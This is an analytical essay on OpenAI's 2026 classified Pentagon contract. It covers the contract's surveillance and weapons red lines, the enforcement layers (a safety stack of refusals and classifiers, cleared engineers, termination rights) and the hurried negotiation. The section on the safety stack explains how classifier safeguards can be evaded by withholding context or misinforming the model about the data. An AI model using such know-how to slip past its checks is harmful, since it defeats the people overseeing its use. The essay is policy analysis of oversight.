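OpenAI listed technical checks on the model, security-cleared staff and the right to end the contract as protections for the red lines, in addition to the contract's clauses. It wrote that the way it deployed the model would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed".

These safeguards matter most when a use is lawful but crosses a red line, like the drone that picks its own targets inside an approved zone. The published weapons clause probably allows that drone, so another safeguard would have to stop it.

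### What the safety stack could catch

OpenAI calls its technical checks a "safety stack". One part is the model itself, which OpenAI trains to refuse some requests. Another is a set of classifiers, separate programs that check whether requests or answers fall into a forbidden category. A classifier can block a request or flag it for a person to review later. Because the model runs on central servers, OpenAI could keep updating the classifiers after the Pentagon started using the model.

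Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told staff on the afternoon of 27 February that the government was willing to let OpenAI build its own stack. He later told them that if a model refused a task, no agency could compel it to comply, according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*.

If that is right, the stack is OpenAI's best safeguard, because a classifier could prevent a forbidden search, while a contract clause lets the company complain afterward. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, is critical of the deal, but in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) she called the stack perhaps "the most meaningful protection available", at least on paper.

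A classifier can check only what reaches the model. For example, an analyst could upload a table of phone identifiers, times and coordinates, and ask which phones were at the same address overnight. The table might not show that the owners are American or that the agency bought the records. Likewise, a model that ranks vehicles as targets can't determine whether an officer will review the list or a program will send it straight to a drone.

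Amodei made this argument in a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked in early March. He wrote that getting around a model's refusals is often "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He described such safeguards in military use as "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater".

Amodei had just lost the work to OpenAI, and his percentages are a guess. His technical point still seems right, and it applies equally to Anthropic's models. But it holds less well for careless users. A request for the names of everyone at a protest in Chicago contains most of the information a classifier needs. A classifier that examined many requests together might also detect, for example, thousands of strike recommendations an hour, more than any officer could read. The stack would probably catch open violations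 but miss disguised ones. Astral Codex Ten concluded that OpenAI had shared too little about it for outsiders to judge.

### Who decides what the stack may block

Even a perfect classifier can enforce OpenAI's limits only if OpenAI is allowed to block requests that violate them. The contract allows all lawful purposes, and OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack. If the stack blocks a lawful search because OpenAI considers it mass surveillance, those two terms conflict, and Tillipman found nothing in the published language that determines which prevails. In his January memorandum, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models without "usage policy constraints", a phrase Tillipman reads as covering technical refusals as well as contract terms.

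In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the newsletter writer thezvi reported that the Pentagon and Anthropic both apparently believed a company with an "all lawful use" contract could not legally design its stack to refuse lawful requests, unless the contract made an exception. He relies partly on unnamed sources and says the belief may be mistaken. If it is correct, the surveillance language of 2 March does more than its wording suggests, because it gives OpenAI grounds to build a classifier that blocks requests to track Americans. The weapons clause gives OpenAI much weaker grounds for a classifier because it restricts so little.

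Altman's remarks make the right to refuse sound fragile. He told staff that the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions* quotes him as saying, "You do not get to make operational decisions." Tillipman quotes his hope that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. If the Pentagon tolerates refusals because OpenAI's models are good, it may stop once a competitor's models are as good.

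It is odd that the Pentagon agreed to this, because OpenAI's classifiers, if they work as described, could refuse a lawful request in the middle of an operation. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto, although Anthropic had no way to interrupt an operation. Perhaps the Pentagon cared less about vetoes than it claimed, or perhaps it didn't expect the stack to block anything lawful. Tillipman's explanation is closer to the second, as she thinks the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk of a supplier disabling the system mid-operation.

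### Cleared staff

OpenAI promised to send engineers with security clearances to help the government, and to keep cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". Unlike a classifier, an engineer who sees a table of phone locations can ask where it came from.

However, "in the loop" normally describes someone whose approval a decision needs, and OpenAI didn't claim its staff would approve anything. It wrote that the researchers would "help improve systems over time", which sounds more like maintenance than supervision. The national security lawyer Astral Codex Ten consulted was very sceptical that the Pentagon would give OpenAI's people a meaningful role in sensitive work.

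A clearance also doesn't entitle its holder to see every operation, since staff on classified networks can normally see only what their job requires. An engineer who noticed a violation could not tell the press or any colleague without a clearance, which might include some of the executives who would have to decide how to respond.

The engineer might also be unable to tell whether a use was illegal. Laperruque cites the secret Justice Department memos of 2001, which approved dragnet surveillance of Americans on very poor legal reasoning. Officials treated the memos as law for years before the government withdrew them. An OpenAI employee who objected to a similar programme would presumably hear that government lawyers had approved it, and would be unable to check their reasoning.

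### Termination for breach

If the Pentagon violates the terms, OpenAI says it could end the contract, "as with any contract". But under the ordinary rules for government contracts, a company in a dispute usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards, which can take months or years. Those rules don't automatically apply to agreements known as "other transactions", where each side has only the rights it negotiated.

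In March, Tillipman could not tell which kind of contract OpenAI had signed. Records released since indicate that the classified deal amended the company's 2025 prototype agreement. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a procurement database entry, lists that agreement as an "other transaction." OpenAI's power to suspend service or leave the deal therefore depends on clauses it hasn't published.

Termination would also come too late to prevent a forbidden use, because the surveillance or strike would have happened by the time OpenAI had learned of it, argued about it and withdrawn. OpenAI also might not be able to leave quickly. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude running if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

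OpenAI's threat to leave might still deter officials who depend on its model. But the threat weakened somewhat on 1 May, when the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with OpenAI and six other companies. Having more suppliers makes it easier for the Pentagon to do without OpenAI. MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026) quotes the agreements' purpose as "lawful operational use". It is unclear whether OpenAI's May agreement kept, replaced or added to the February terms.

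### Does the contract freeze the law?

OpenAI also responded to concerns that the Pentagon would rewrite its rules. It said the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies of February 2026, even if they later change. Such a freeze could help OpenAI's red lines and wouldn't weaken them, because the Pentagon would still have to obey any stricter law.

The published text supports this for one document, Directive 3000.09, which it dates in the sentence on testing weapons. It doesn't date the surveillance authorities. The year in FISA's full name can't fix which version applies, because the contract would then refer to the 1978 version, without Section 702, which Congress added 30 years later, and nobody has suggested that it does.

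The opening permission to use the system for "all lawful purposes" has no date either, and Astral Codex Ten's understanding is that the later clauses don't automatically override it. If a new law or order permitted some kind of surveillance, the Pentagon could rely on that permission. The March language begins with "applicable laws", which a lawyer called "a moving target" in an informal opinion quoted by thezvi.

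Two changes since February show how this might work in practice. Trump's order to update Directive 3000.09 could lead to weaker testing rules, but OpenAI has a decent argument that the 2023 rules still bind the Pentagon when it uses OpenAI's models. Section 702 has also expired. If the president rewrote Executive Order 12333 to fill the gap, the Pentagon would surely say that the contract refers to the new version, and nothing OpenAI has published contradicts that.

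The contract may have a general clause elsewhere that fixes the date for everything. Such a clause would have been easy to draft, since "as in effect on 27 February 2026" would be enough. Tillipman thinks the public can't assess the freeze without the full agreement. Even if the freeze were well drafted, someone would have to apply it. Pentagon staff would be following the new rules while OpenAI tried to hold them to the old ones through its classifiers or engineers.

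### OpenAI's comparison with Anthropic

OpenAI argued that these layers protect better than the approach of other labs, which it said had reduced their models' guardrails and "relied primarily on usage policies". A usage policy works only if the customer follows it, or if the supplier discovers a breach and can act on it. OpenAI claims that its own checks would work even if the Pentagon broke its promise, and that a violation would have to get past several of them.

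The California court gave this argument some support when it found that Anthropic could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. In an example from The Intercept, Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know.

Thezvi disputes the contrast, saying that the government version of Claude also had trained refusals, classifiers that could block or flag requests, and Anthropic engineers who could monitor queries. That is hard to reconcile with the court's description, which deserves more weight because it rests on undisputed facts. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since Anthropic could have trained refusals into Claude and helped install classifiers without being able to monitor the system afterwards. If so, OpenAI had a real advantage in running its own checks, but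 exaggerated how little Anthropic had done.

A stronger criticism is that OpenAI's layers are not very independent. A classifier, an engineer and a lawyer considering termination all depend on information the Pentagon controls, and on the Pentagon accepting that OpenAI may object to lawful uses. Astral Codex Ten questioned how any of the enforcement methods would work unless OpenAI could block certain lawful uses. Boaz Barak, the OpenAI researcher who defended the deal, had suggested that it could. If so, the post said, it was strange that OpenAI had not made this the centre of its argument or published the clause that guarantees it.

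### "Minimal refusal rates"

On 8 September 2026, The Intercept published records from its lawsuit that bear on refusals. In the disputed version of P00003, the modification that expanded OpenAI's prototype agreement, OpenAI's tasks include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". That version defines them as models that "have minimal refusal rates". The document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates only that OpenAI accepted some version of P00003.

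If OpenAI accepted that definition, it promised the Pentagon a model that would rarely refuse requests, three weeks before it presented refusals as a main protection for its red lines. But OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the document seemed to be an earlier draft, that OpenAI "rejected that language", and that the signed agreement doesn't contain it.

The government changed its account of the document several times. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the under secretary for research and engineering, blamed "stray voltage or wires crossing" and promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer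 said the document was not the final version and that the government would share the "correct document" later. As of early December, it does not appear to have done so.

The simplest explanation that fits the denials is that the Pentagon proposed the phrase, OpenAI removed it, both signed a version without it on 6 February, and an official later released the wrong file. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of the files it received was marked as a draft. The timing of the retraction looks suspicious, although the government would also have issued it then if OpenAI had spotted a genuine mistake.

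The denials also differ slightly. Evans said OpenAI had "never agreed" to such language. The Pentagon's spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said only that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That could still be true if an earlier contract contained the phrase, or if other words had the same effect. Evans's statement is more useful because the corrected document could prove it false.

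Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards". That is possible, but "minimal" could also mean as few refusals as the red lines allow. A military model needs to refuse less than the public version of ChatGPT, which declines to help prioritize targets for airstrikes. OpenAI could also have relied on classifiers outside the model, though its safety stack would then have had one fewer layer.

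Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the draft shows that the Pentagon wanted to minimize refusals, in keeping with Hegseth's memorandum from the month before.

### The amendment of 27 February

The Intercept also obtained an amended contract document dated the day of the announcement. It provides for OpenAI to embed engineers with the military to help government employees install and use the system. The engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or field. This supports OpenAI's claim that it would have its own staff inside the military. But in the text The Intercept describes, the engineers' job is to help the customer, and nothing gives them the power to block a particular use of the system.

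The amendment has the same heading on "Mission Models" as the disputed document, but the government blacked out all the amendment's text under that heading. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the amendment keeps, removes or changes the wording about "minimal refusal rates."

The government also redacted all of a section called "System Oversight". The section may give OpenAI the right to run its own stack and refuse lawful requests, a right critics asked the company to show them. It could equally describe the Pentagon's supervision of its own users. According to thezvi, Michael proposed a clause in the negotiations with Anthropic under which the department would ensure "appropriate human oversight" and "retain the ability to override or disable the AI system". A similar clause under "System Oversight" would give OpenAI no power.

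The released Google and xAI papers have no such section, but OpenAI's is the only released contract that covers classified networks. The Intercept is still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies. Their classified agreements may have the same section, so it's unclear whether OpenAI negotiated something its competitors didn't.

The amendment is evidence both for and against Kalinowski's complaint that OpenAI announced the deal "without the guardrails defined". It is dated the day of the announcement and has a section on oversight, which suggests that the two parties had put something about guardrails in writing. But it can't show how complete those terms were, or whether both sides had signed them before Altman posted that evening. The paper of 6 February helps even less, because it shows an earlier agreement to expand the work, and the parts The Intercept has published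 don't mention the red lines.

Connie LaRossa, who led OpenAI's US national security policy, said on 4 March that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder. OpenAI and the Pentagon had set aside three months to settle open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms and the situations in which the military would use the models. LaRossa may partly have meant the new surveillance language, which the two sides had reportedly not yet signed. But the technical mechanisms are the safety stack, so OpenAI was still working out what the stack would be five days after the announcement.

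## How OpenAI decided, announced and revised the deal

If OpenAI was still negotiating its safeguards on 4 March, Kalinowski had good reason to think the 27 February announcement came too early. Whether her wider complaint, that the red lines "deserved more deliberation", is justified depends on how long the talks lasted and who at OpenAI examined the terms.

### Three days of talks

Altman and Michael discussed a classified deal by phone on Wednesday 25 February, the day after Hegseth gave Anthropic its deadline. They had a rough framework within a day, according to *How talks between anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*, a New York Times account by Frenkel, Metz and Barnes based on interviews with a dozen people. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and won the right to put its own technical guardrails on the models. The two men were settling the final details by phone at 10 p.m.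 on Friday. Bloomberg Law's report of the announcement is stamped 10:12, so Altman apparently announced the deal within minutes of finishing it.

Michael seems to have approached OpenAI first. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site summarizing a New Yorker investigation, quotes him as saying he "needed to hurry and find alternatives" to Anthropic. "I called Sam, and he was willing to jump," he recalled. Michael also told Fortune (2026) that he wanted all the labs on the same terms "because I need redundancy".

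OpenAI had done some preparation before that call. It wrote on 28 February that it had stayed out of classified work because its safeguards weren't ready, and that it had since been working to change this, but it gave no dates. The published parts of the 6 February papers don't mention the red lines, so the 25 February call is the earliest firm date for talks about these terms, although engineers may have been working on the safeguards for months.

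### Who examined the terms

OpenAI's posts about the deal don't identify who approved it. Altman himself negotiated with Michael. Mulligan and Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, presumably took part too, since both spoke to staff about the deal on the day.

Neither OpenAI's account nor the one by Frenkel and colleagues mentions a vote by the board or a review by its safety committee. This is weak evidence that neither took place, because directors could have approved the deal in a short call that nobody reported. At least one director, Paul Nakasone, would have understood the subject. He is a retired general who had run the NSA, and OpenAI appointed him to the board in 2024, according to *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026). Whether Altman consulted him is not public.

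OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) describes the company's formal safety review for advanced models, which examines what a model can do and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The review wouldn't normally catch a badly drafted contract clause, such as one that forbids a use only where Pentagon policy "requires human control".

OpenAI's staff learned about the deal late. Altman told them in a note on Thursday evening that OpenAI was seeking a deal, probably after he and Michael had drafted the framework. At a company meeting on Friday afternoon, he said that an agreement was emerging and that the government was willing to put OpenAI's red lines in the contract, according to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026). The meeting took place after Trump's order at 3:47 p.m. and before Fortune first reported on the meeting at 5:43 p.m.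 Employees therefore had between four and a half and six and a half hours to react before the announcement, and there is no sign that they had the text of the agreement.

Leaders told the meeting that foreign surveillance had been the hardest issue for them. That afternoon, Michael told Anthropic that the Pentagon wanted to collect and analyse commercial bulk data on Americans, such as locations and web browsing. OpenAI's leaders may have discussed this too, as Goldman had only one source and a summary of the meeting, and so could have missed it. But the clause they published the next day didn't mention bought data.

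OpenAI had taken far longer over a less sensitive deal. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to put ChatGPT on the unclassified genai.mil network after "months of deliberation" about whether employees would accept it. That deal also allowed "all lawful uses", but it supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails. I don't think those months settled whether OpenAI could accept the phrase for classified networks, because these are used for intelligence analysis and targeting, where a lawful use is much more likely to cross a red line.

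Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team, recalls in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that managers often asked her for feedback on those policies. She left in June 2025, and it is not known whether anyone did the same job in February.

### Altman's reason for the hurry

Altman admitted twice that OpenAI had moved too fast, but he meant slightly different things each time. On Saturday 28 February, while answering questions on X, he said the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). On Monday, in a memo to staff that he then posted publicly, he wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He added that the issues were complex and needed "clear communication", and that the result "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

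In the first remark, Altman conceded that the deal itself was rushed. The second was mostly about the announcement and how it looked. He did not say in either remark that the terms were inadequate or that he should have consulted more people. Kalinowski went further than anything he conceded by saying that the guardrails were not "defined".

He said he moved quickly because he wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the labs. Kahn describes a fear that the government might nationalise an AI company or force one to supply its technology. The fear was plausible because Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act that week.

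But the timing fits this explanation poorly. Hegseth had announced Anthropic's designation almost five hours before Altman and Michael finished the deal, so it came too late to prevent the designation. The framework may even have made the designation more likely. Frenkel and colleagues call the framework Michael's "ace up his sleeve", because he had a replacement ready when Anthropic asked for more time.

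Altman could still have hoped that the deal would help reverse the designation by showing that a lab and the Pentagon could agree on limits. He asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms and kept criticizing the designation in public. But according to Engadget, he also said that weekend that he didn't know the details of Anthropic's agreement or how it differed from OpenAI's, so he couldn't have known whether the same terms would satisfy Anthropic. His statement is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim, published that Saturday, that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's.

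There was no obvious operational reason to finish that night either. Trump had given the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude. OpenAI also lacked the security accreditation for the classified systems where Claude was running, according to Hvylya, though a $50 billion deal announced that morning integrated its technology into Amazon's cloud, which the Pentagon uses heavily. Michael needed a replacement quickly, so Altman probably had enough leverage to ask for another week. He may have feared that xAI would take the work, or wanted it for OpenAI. In either case, he could also have sincerely wanted to calm things down.

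Altman said that if the deal led to de-escalation, "we will look like geniuses", and if not, people would go on seeing OpenAI as "rushed and uncareful". It did not de-escalate the dispute with Anthropic, which received its formal designation on 4 March and was still fighting it in court in November. Other labs did reach classified agreements by May, but the Pentagon wanted several suppliers anyway, so it's hard to credit OpenAI's deal with that.

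### What employees could influence

Many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter that week supporting Anthropic's refusal and opposing its designation as a supply-chain risk. Hvylya reports that OpenAI and Google employees had hundreds of signatures between them. Altman could therefore have expected objections to a deal that accepted the phrase Anthropic had refused, although the letter was about Anthropic's dispute and doesn't show what the signatories thought of OpenAI's terms.

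At least one employee criticized the contract publicly. Leo Gao, who works on keeping AI models aligned with human intentions, wrote on X that OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes" and added "window dressing" to make it look more restrictive. Altman, Mulligan and Boaz Barak then tried to reassure worried colleagues by explaining the deal in more detail, according to The Information, a technology news site.

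Altman first took staff questions about the finished deal at a company meeting on Tuesday 3 March, NDTV reported. He told employees they "don't get to weigh in on" military actions such as the Iran strike or the Venezuela invasion, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. He also said Hegseth would have final authority over how the Pentagon used the technology, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept.

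Altman's remarks, though they sound dismissive, are about particular military operations, over which Anthropic also disclaimed any say. He was not telling employees that they had no say in which contracts OpenAI signs. But if employees have no influence once the Pentagon is using a model, they can affect its use only before the company signs. Here that period lasted about three days, and most employees knew about the talks for about one. This seems to me the best argument for Kalinowski's complaint, and it would hold even if every clause in the contract were good.

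Employees and outsiders who wanted to check the terms afterwards had little success. Mulligan promised a "clear and more comprehensive explanation" of the relevant parts of the contract, but she hadn't provided it by 3 March, when she told an X user that she didn't agree she was obliged to share contract language.

OpenAI said it withheld the full contract because government rules prevent it from publishing an agreement about a classified system. The rules may well bar publication of the whole document, but OpenAI had already published the clauses it considered relevant, so it evidently had some choice about what to release. The Pentagon later released a redacted version of the 27 February paperwork to The Intercept.

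### The revision of 2 March

After the criticism, removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent in a day, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower cited by Engadget, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. On 1 March, Axios pointed out in *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) that the contract didn't explicitly prohibit the collection of Americans' publicly available information. Altman went back to Michael to rework the contract, and they agreed on the new surveillance language by Monday night.

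That weekend Mulligan had told questioners that "we can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets". The revision restricts using OpenAI's system to track Americans with such data, which is the protection people had been asking her about. It doesn't stop the Pentagon from buying the data, so her statement remains literally true.

Within three days OpenAI obtained a significant limit that it hadn't secured on Friday. Perhaps it hadn't asked for one. Mulligan's mistaken belief that the Pentagon had no authority to analyse such data at scale makes this plausible, and if so, a few more days of legal review might have caught the gap before the announcement. Or OpenAI may have asked on Friday and been refused. Michael was pressing Anthropic to permit work on commercial data that afternoon, so he could hardly have conceded the point to OpenAI. In that case, the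 public backlash secured the limit, and longer deliberation inside OpenAI might have achieved little.

It is also unclear whether the revision was signed. Axios reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on the language but had not formally signed it. Altman wrote in his memo that OpenAI was "going to amend" the deal, while OpenAI wrote in its post that the parties had "worked together to add" the language, as if the change had already been made. The records released to The Intercept include only one contract for OpenAI's classified work, dated 27 February, before the revision. The parties may have signed the new terms later, but no signed copy is public.

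Kalinowski resigned on 7 March, five days after OpenAI published a stricter surveillance clause than the one from February. If she had left on 1 March, her words about surveillance would read as a criticism of the February clause. Her later departure could mean that she thought the revised terms still fell short, particularly on weapons, or that no amendment could repair a decision made without proper discussion.

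The events of those five days fit the second explanation at least as well as the first. Altman held his meeting, Mulligan declined to share the wording, and LaRossa said that the safeguards were still under negotiation. None of this would have done much to encourage an employee who had hoped for a more careful process after the weekend. But deciding to leave a senior job takes time, so Kalinowski may have made up her mind before any of this happened.

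### Anthropic's longer negotiation

Anthropic had argued with the Pentagon about "all lawful uses" since the fall of 2025. According to Frenkel and colleagues, people on both sides thought by the last Friday that they were only a few words apart on surveillance. Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under FISA. In return, it wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on unclassified commercial data about Americans.

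Anthropic's position was much more precise than the one OpenAI published the next day. Anthropic had identified the type of data that existing law left unprotected and was willing to concede other points to protect it. OpenAI addressed the same issue only after outsiders complained. Months of argument had presumably helped Anthropic work out which concession mattered most.

Anthropic's slow negotiation ended without a contract, so the comparison doesn't show that taking longer produces a better one. Its talks weren't especially orderly either. The leaders disliked each other, and the talks ended when Michael demanded to speak to Amodei minutes before the deadline and was told Amodei was in a meeting. Kalinowski was asking for deliberation, which takes some time, but a company can negotiate for months without its staff or board examining the terms. This account doesn't show how widely Anthropic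 consulted its own employees.

### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI's first promise was to join a working group. On 2 March it wrote that the Pentagon planned to bring together leaders from the AI labs, cloud providers and the Pentagon's own policy and operational staff. OpenAI's main posts on national security in July and August don't mention the group, so it's unclear whether it ever met. It would have been a forum for discussion between the companies and their customer, with no stated power over contracts.

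The more substantial change came on 8 July, when OpenAI published national security principles. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the company held listening sessions for staff and involved employees from research, safety, policy and other teams. It also brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process and give his independent judgment. This process was close to the deliberation Kalinowski said was missing, though it took place four months after she left.

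In the principles, OpenAI promises a "set process" for reviewing national security and law enforcement work. Decisions are meant to build up precedent, like case law, which the company will share internally where legal and security rules allow.

What happened in February could happen again under these rules. A Pentagon official could call on a Wednesday and want a deal by Friday, and the principles don't specify who would review the proposal, how long they would have, or whether Altman could go ahead over their objections. They also don't give the board a role. Sharing precedents would help employees understand past decisions but wouldn't give them a say in future decisions.

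The principles are clearer about lethal force than anything OpenAI published in the spring. In them, OpenAI rejects systems that choose and attack targets on their own without "appropriate levels of human authorization" and limits set by people. "Authorization" is also Kalinowski's word, but OpenAI adds that appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must decide in advance what type of target the system may engage, for how long and over what area.

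That describes almost exactly the drone that chooses armoured vehicles inside a zone a commander has approved. OpenAI's principles could permit such a drone after "heightened scrutiny". Yet in the post introducing them, OpenAI repeated its February line that its technology may not "direct autonomous weapons systems" and called the two consistent. They are consistent only if the February line always prohibited less than it appeared to. The principles openly contradict Kalinowski's position if she wanted a person to approve each strike, but come fairly close to it if she would have accepted approval of a whole mission.

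They also address cases where an officer approves targets too quickly to think about them. OpenAI wrote that human judgment must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and that reviewers may lack the capacity to assess what a system gives them. It set no minimum review time per target, but neither its contract clause nor its February red lines had addressed the problem.

In February OpenAI reassured the public that it could "independently verify" that the Pentagon was respecting its red lines. In August it offered $5 million in training, technical support and credits to government bodies that oversee national security work, and wrote that it "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it". The two statements don't strictly conflict, because a company can check how a customer uses its product without supervising the government as a whole. But OpenAI has shifted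 its emphasis from its own checks to public institutions, which is probably where most of the responsibility belongs.

OpenAI has also hired more people from the Pentagon. In November it named Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army secretary two months earlier, as a senior counselor to advise its partners on using AI for national security. Gwanhoo Lee, an American University professor quoted by Rogelberg, sees such hires as a way to strengthen OpenAI's business with government agencies. The description of Driscoll's role doesn't include reviewing OpenAI's own deals, though former officials may be better at spotting weak contract language.

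The same uncertainty applies to Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promotes an event where she was due to speak. Despite the headline, the text describes her only as the lead for "national security strategic initiatives". She may help to apply the July principles, but the article doesn't mention any power to approve or block a contract.
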